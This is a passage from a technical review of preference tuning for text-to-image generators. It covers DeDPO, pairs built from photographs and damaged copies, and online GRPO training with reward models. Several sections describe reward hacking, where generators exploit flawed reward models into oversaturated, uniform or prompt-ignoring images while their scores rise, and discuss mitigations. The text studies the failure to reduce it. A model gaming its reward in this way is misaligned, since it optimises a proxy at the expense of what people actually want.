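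PickScore's prediction is close to the human result in both rows. This suggests that PickScore can measure small average differences, even though it was used in choosing the training data. People prefer an image from DeDPO to one from naive mixing only about 11 times out of 20.

The AI judge may exaggerate differences between generators because it is more consistent than people are. If one generator's images are slightly sharper on most prompts, a judge that always prefers the sharper image will choose that generator most of the time, while people, who differ in taste and sometimes choose almost at random, will split more evenly. Counting reward-model wins instead of averaging the scores has the same effect. In the test where people labelled half the pairs, DeDPO's images had a higher ImageReward than naive mixing's on 64% of prompts, but the difference in PickScore implies that people would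 prefer them only about 54% of the time.

An AI judge's consistency can explain why it magnifies a preference but not why it reverses one. Preferences shared between the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the labeller, Qwen2.5-VL, are at best a partial explanation. Both are vision-language models, so they might share preferences that people don't have, and DeDPO was trained on Qwen2.5-VL's labels while the fully supervised model was not. But naive mixing uses those labels without correction, so a judge with the same preferences should have favoured it over DeDPO, and Gemini strongly preferred DeDPO. Having people and Gemini rate the same image pairs would show which kinds of images they disagree on.

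## Pairs ordered by construction and live AI rewards, 2025 to 2026

DeDPO uses human labels to correct an AI labeller's mistakes. Some researchers instead build image pairs whose order they know in advance, so nobody has to label them. Others abandon fixed pairs and have an AI model score new images throughout training, which makes that model's systematic errors more harmful.

### Photographs and damaged copies

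In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues point out that even the winning images in Pick-a-Pic often have visible flaws. They used professional photographs as winners and damaged copies of the same photographs as losers:

1. They took 25,096 photographs from HPDv3, the dataset behind HPSv3, and kept the 10,475 with above-average colourfulness.
2. A detection network, U²-Net, marked the salient region of each photograph, the part that draws the eye.
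3. A version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 redrew that region from the photograph's caption. This model is weak by current standards, so the redrawn part often has errors, while the background stays the same.
4. PickScore scored both versions, and the team dropped pairs with too small a gap, which left 4,041.
5. They kept the 512 pairs whose photographs had the highest PickScores.

The process takes about 52 hours on one graphics card and needs no human labels. However, PickScore filters the pairs in the last two steps, so their order depends on PickScore as well as on how they were constructed.

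Training directly on these pairs helps only a little, probably because photographs differ so much from what the generator produces. Chen and colleagues therefore first move the generator towards the photographs, with a loss from Diffusion-DRO, the method of *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*. It compares a photograph with an image that the generator itself has recently made. With $\Delta$ as the change in denoising error relative to the reference model, as in Diffusion-DPO, the loss at one timestep is

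$$L=\max\big(m,\;\Delta^{\text{photo}}-\Delta^{\text{own}}\big)$$

The loss falls as the generator improves more on the photograph than on its own image. Unlike in plain DPO, a pair stops affecting training once the difference reaches the threshold $m$, here −0.001. The second stage is ordinary Diffusion-DPO on the 512 pairs, with the model from the first stage as the reference.

In the results below, DeQA is a model that rates technical image quality:

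| Training | SD 1.5: ImageReward | SD 1.5: HPSv3 | SD 1.5: DeQA | SD 3.5 Medium: ImageReward | SD 3.5 Medium: HPSv3 | SD 3.5 Medium: DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 5.98 | 3.70 | 0.79 | 10.03 | 4.09 |
| Diffusion-DPO, 851,000 human-labelled pairs | 0.33 | 6.80 | 3.78 | 0.97 | 10.79 | 3.96 |
| Two stages, 512 constructed pairs | 0.38 | 7.33 | 3.96 | 1.08 | 12.77 | 4.26 |

The constructed pairs do better in every column. Their lead is largest on HPSv3, but this is also the least independent evidence, because HPSv3 was trained on the dataset that supplied the photographs and may already give higher scores to images that look like them. The ImageReward leads of 0.05 and 0.11 are better evidence, but they depend on the filtering. When Chen and colleagues skipped it, the ImageReward gain on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 0.22 to 0.06, below the 0.17 gain from human labels.

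### Do such pairs teach more than their own defects?

The generator may learn to avoid only the damage that the researchers built in, since a badly redrawn face cannot show that people prefer one composition or colour scheme to another. Chen and colleagues' tests of the separate stages partly support this concern. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, training on the damaged pairs alone raises DeQA by 0.23, nearly all of the full method's gain of 0.26, but raises HPSv3 by only 0.13, compared with 1.35 for the full method. The first stage alone raises DeQA by 0.05 and HPSv3 by 0.85. The damaged pairs mainly improve technical quality, and most of the gain in preference scores comes from moving towards the photographs.

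Chen and colleagues answer the objection with two tests. First, they made the losing images in other ways, either redrawing the region with a stronger model or generating a whole new image from the caption, and the scores hardly changed. The exact defects therefore matter little, though the first stage, which contributes much of the gain, was the same each time. Second, they tested whether training on photographs helps with other styles. Eighteen people compared images for 15 anime prompts and 15 concept art prompts. The new generator beat the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 11 prompts in each style. It beat Diffusion-DPO on 9 anime prompts and 10 concept art prompts, which could easily be chance.

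Using popular AI-generated images from the website Civitai as winners raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's ImageReward score to 0.74, almost twice the score with photographs. Civitai's users had in effect chosen these images, so this version replaces pairwise labels with another kind of human judgment.

### Other ways to get a loser

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Direct Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, create the losing image during training by degrading the winner or breaking its match with the prompt. In an earlier version, *SUDO*, the default loser is simply another image drawn at random from the training set, which almost never fits the prompt. The loss gives equal weight to ordinary training on the winner and to Diffusion-DPO on the pair. These are ImageReward scores on Pick-a-Pic prompts:

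| Training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.15 | 0.51 |
| Winning images only | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Diffusion-DPO with human-labelled pairs | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Random image as loser | 0.71 | 1.04 |
| Winner with parts swapped as loser | 0.24 | not tested |
| Blurred winner as loser | 0.04 | not tested |

Random losers work well, although Diffusion-DPO scores higher on PickScore with Stable Diffusion XL, 22.57 to 22.34. Training with blurred or scrambled losers gives worse results than training with no losers. Peng and colleagues conclude that heavy degradation is harmful. Another possible reason is that the generator rarely makes such images, so learning to avoid them helps little. Deliberately added defects seem to help when they resemble the generator's own mistakes, as Chen and colleagues' redrawn regions do.

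Diffusion-DRO uses the generator's own recent images as losers, so it needs no separate ones. Yi-Lun Wu and colleagues used it to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 500 good examples from Pick-a-Pic. Its images scored higher on ImageReward than Diffusion-DPO's for 84% of prompts. That share fell to 56% when Diffusion-DPO started from a model already trained on the same 500 images. In the same comparison on other prompts, human raters preferred Diffusion-DRO's images 57% of the time. The good examples therefore account for much of the gain. Like ROPO, the method assumes that the generator's own outputs are the worse ones. *Bridging SFT and DPO for Diffusion Model Alignment with Self-Sampling Preference Optimization* (2024) also trains on the generator's own samples, but it switches from DPO to ordinary fine-tuning so that training reflects the samples' actual quality.

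In all three methods, the labelling problem becomes one of choosing good examples rather than ordering pairs. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the winners are images that people had preferred. HPSv2 picked the 500 examples for Diffusion-DRO, and PickScore picked the 512 photographs. If the scorer that picks the examples is biased towards illustrations, the generator will learn that bias even though every pair is in the "right" order.

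### Scoring new images during training

Since mid-2025, much of the research on preference tuning has moved to online reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores images as the generator makes them. Two papers from May 2025 started this: Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, and Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*. Both adapt Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method for language models. Many current generators use flow matching, a relative of diffusion that normally turns a given starting noise into exactly one image. Reinforcement learning needs variety to compare, so both teams add randomness to each generation step. Training then repeats this cycle:

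1. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt.
2. The reward model gives each finished image $i$ a score $R_i$.
3. The algorithm computes each image's advantage, $A_i=(R_i-\text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$, within the group.
4. An update makes the generation steps behind images with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A KL penalty can hold the generator near the reference model.

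Live rewards work very well when a program can check the image. Liu and colleagues used an object detector to reward Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for the right objects, counts, colours and positions, and its GenEval benchmark score rose from 63% to 95%. No such check exists for beauty or realism, so trainers score those with models such as PickScore or HPSv2.

### Why a consistent error does more damage

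With fixed pairs, a labeller's errors can affect only the images in the dataset. In live training, the generator can find images that the reward model overrates and make more of them, which researchers call reward hacking.

In theory, DPO and live training share the same ideal generator, which reweights the reference model by $\exp(r/\beta)$ for a reward $r$ and a penalty strength $\beta$. If one image in 1,000 from the reference model has an oversaturated look that people don't prefer but that the reward model overrates by $8\beta$, the odds of that look rise by a factor of about 3,000, and the ideal generator produces it 75% of the time. With DPO, 5,000 fixed pairs would contain only about ten such images, so wrong labels on them would have little effect. In live training, every update makes the look more common, so the next groups contain more images that get the inflated reward.

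In this example, doubling the penalty cuts the share of oversaturated images to 5%, and halving it raises the share to nearly 100%. But the penalty applies whether or not the reward is correct, so strengthening it also limits real improvements.

An image generator can learn to exploit even haphazard errors in a reward model. A reward model that always gives the same image the same score repeats its mistake whenever that image or a close copy appears, so its errors do not average out as independent random label flips would.

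### Rising scores, worse images

Xue and colleagues trained the generator FLUX on HPSv2.1, an updated HPSv2, without a KL penalty:

| Measure | FLUX | Trained on HPSv2.1 | Trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.304 | 0.372 | 0.343 |
| PickScore | 22.4 | 23.0 | 22.8 |
| CLIP score | 0.405 | 0.376 | 0.427 |
| GenEval | 0.659 | 0.561 | 0.687 |

Training on HPSv2.1 alone raised the HPSv2.1 score but made the images look "oily" and follow prompts less well. PickScore also rose, so checking with a second preference model would not have revealed the damage. On the much older Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same training raised GenEval from 0.421 to 0.521, so an imperfect reward can apparently help a weak generator even if it harms a strong one.

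Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, found a similar pattern when training FLUX with HPSv2 as the reward model. The HPSv2 score kept rising while the images became severely oversaturated at around step 160. Training with a different reward model, UnifiedReward, made the images unnaturally dark. In *DiT-Reward* (2026), the reward rose from −0.94 to 5.06, but faces and objects eventually became stiff and frontal, false details accumulated, and the images followed their prompts less closely.

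Average quality scores can also miss a loss of variety. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without the KL penalty, image quality did not suffer, but the images became much more alike. With a suitable penalty, training took longer but reached a similar reward, and the images stayed varied. Xue and colleagues had seen little difference when they left the penalty out. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes image and video generators as more susceptible to reward hacking than language models.

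### Several rewards, or comparisons instead of scores

Adding CLIP reversed the losses in prompt-following but made the gain in HPSv2.1 smaller, as the last column of the FLUX table shows. Xue and colleagues computed advantages separately for the two scores before adding them, so neither dominated because of its scale. CLIP is useful here because it wasn't trained on preference labels and measures how well the image matches the prompt. As with votes on fixed pairs, an ensemble helps only where its members make different mistakes. *DiT-Reward* is mildly encouraging on this point, since two reward models trained on the same preference data distorted the images in somewhat different ways, though both were eventually exploited.

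Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to dividing by the standard deviation when computing the advantage. If a reward model gives similar images nearly equal scores, the division turns tiny differences into large advantages. They replaced the scores with win rates. A vision-language model compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) calls the usual models "pointwise" because they score each image by itself, whereas pairwise models need a second image.

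The table gives results for FLUX on GenEval and on UniGenBench, another test of prompt-following, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge:

| Reward used for training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP scores | 61.8 | 64.9 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 |
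| Win rates from pairwise comparisons | 69.5 | 70.5 |
| Same, with 10% of comparisons flipped at random | 67.9 | 70.1 |

Turning UnifiedReward's scores into win rates reduced the drift towards dark images but accounted for only 0.7 points of the 5.8-point gain on UniGenBench. The rest came with the switch to a different judge, UnifiedReward-Think. With groups of eight images, the comparisons raised the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per step.

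Wang and colleagues' explanation is also incomplete, because their formula divides the win rates by their standard deviation too. Eight nearly identical images in a strict ranking still get advantages from about −1.5 to 1.5. Win rates do limit outliers, though. If one image scores far above seven nearly equal ones, its advantage is about 2.6 with scores and 1.5 with win rates computed from them, so win rates give less influence to an image that exploits the reward model.

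With 10% of comparisons flipped at random, the generator kept 81% of its gain on UniGenBench and 95% on GenEval. But if a judge always prefers illustrations to photographs, the win rates pass that bias on in full.

*Learning What to Trust* (2025) takes a third approach, using a Bayesian method to give uncertain rewards less weight. HPSv3's range of predicted scores could supply the uncertainty estimates. This weighting should reduce the effect of close calls and unfamiliar images, but not of the reward model's confident errors. *Improving Text to Image Generation with Intrinsic Self Confidence Rewards* (2026) replaces the outside reward model with a reward based on the generator's own confidence. This removes the AI labeller's bias, but nothing ensures that the generator is more confident about images people like.

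Developers can also score the generator's own images once, before training. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, use HPSv2.1 to label a fixed set of image pairs and adjust the strength of training to the gap between the two scores. HPSv2.1's biases still enter the labels, but the generator gets no new scores for exploiting them. Constructed pairs can also repair a model that has already been trained. When Chen and colleagues trained a Flow-GRPO model further on their photograph pairs, its lighting and colours became more natural and its style less uniform.

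### Which robust methods carry over

The flip-rate corrections have no effect in GRPO. If a judge flips a share $f$ of its comparisons at random, an image with a true win rate $w$ gets a measured win rate of $f+(1-2f)w$ on average. Robust DPO's formula would undo this by subtracting $f$ and dividing by $1-2f$. But GRPO already subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation to compute the advantage, so the advantage is the same with or without the correction. Conservative DPO's smoothing cancels in the same way.

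Adaptive-DPO, Dr. DPO and RE-PO use the generator's predictions to judge labels, and they will probably work poorly with live AI rewards. During live training, the generator learns to produce images that the reward model scores highly, so agreement between the two is poor evidence that a score is right. These methods would soon treat a consistent error as normal, as Dr. DPO did when label flips depended on answer length.

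Filters are easier to adapt. A trainer could skip groups in which several reward models disagree about the ranking, much as Semi-DPO tests its pairs. It could also skip groups with nearly equal scores, as FiFA does with low-margin pairs. Skipping these close groups would also address the problem Wang and colleagues describe. Neither filter would catch a bias that all the reward models share.

DeDPO's correction could in principle handle such a bias, because it compares AI judgments with human ones on a random sample. But that sample has to come from the generator's current images, so people would need to label new images regularly, and quickly enough that the generator had not changed much before they finished. Reweighting old labels, as Xia and colleagues do for text, would probably fail once the generator has found a new way to exploit the reward. The doubly robust method of Xu and colleagues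 already scores new outputs, but it needs the ratio $p_\theta/p_{\text{ref}}$, which image generators do not readily provide and which becomes more extreme as the generator moves away from the reference model.
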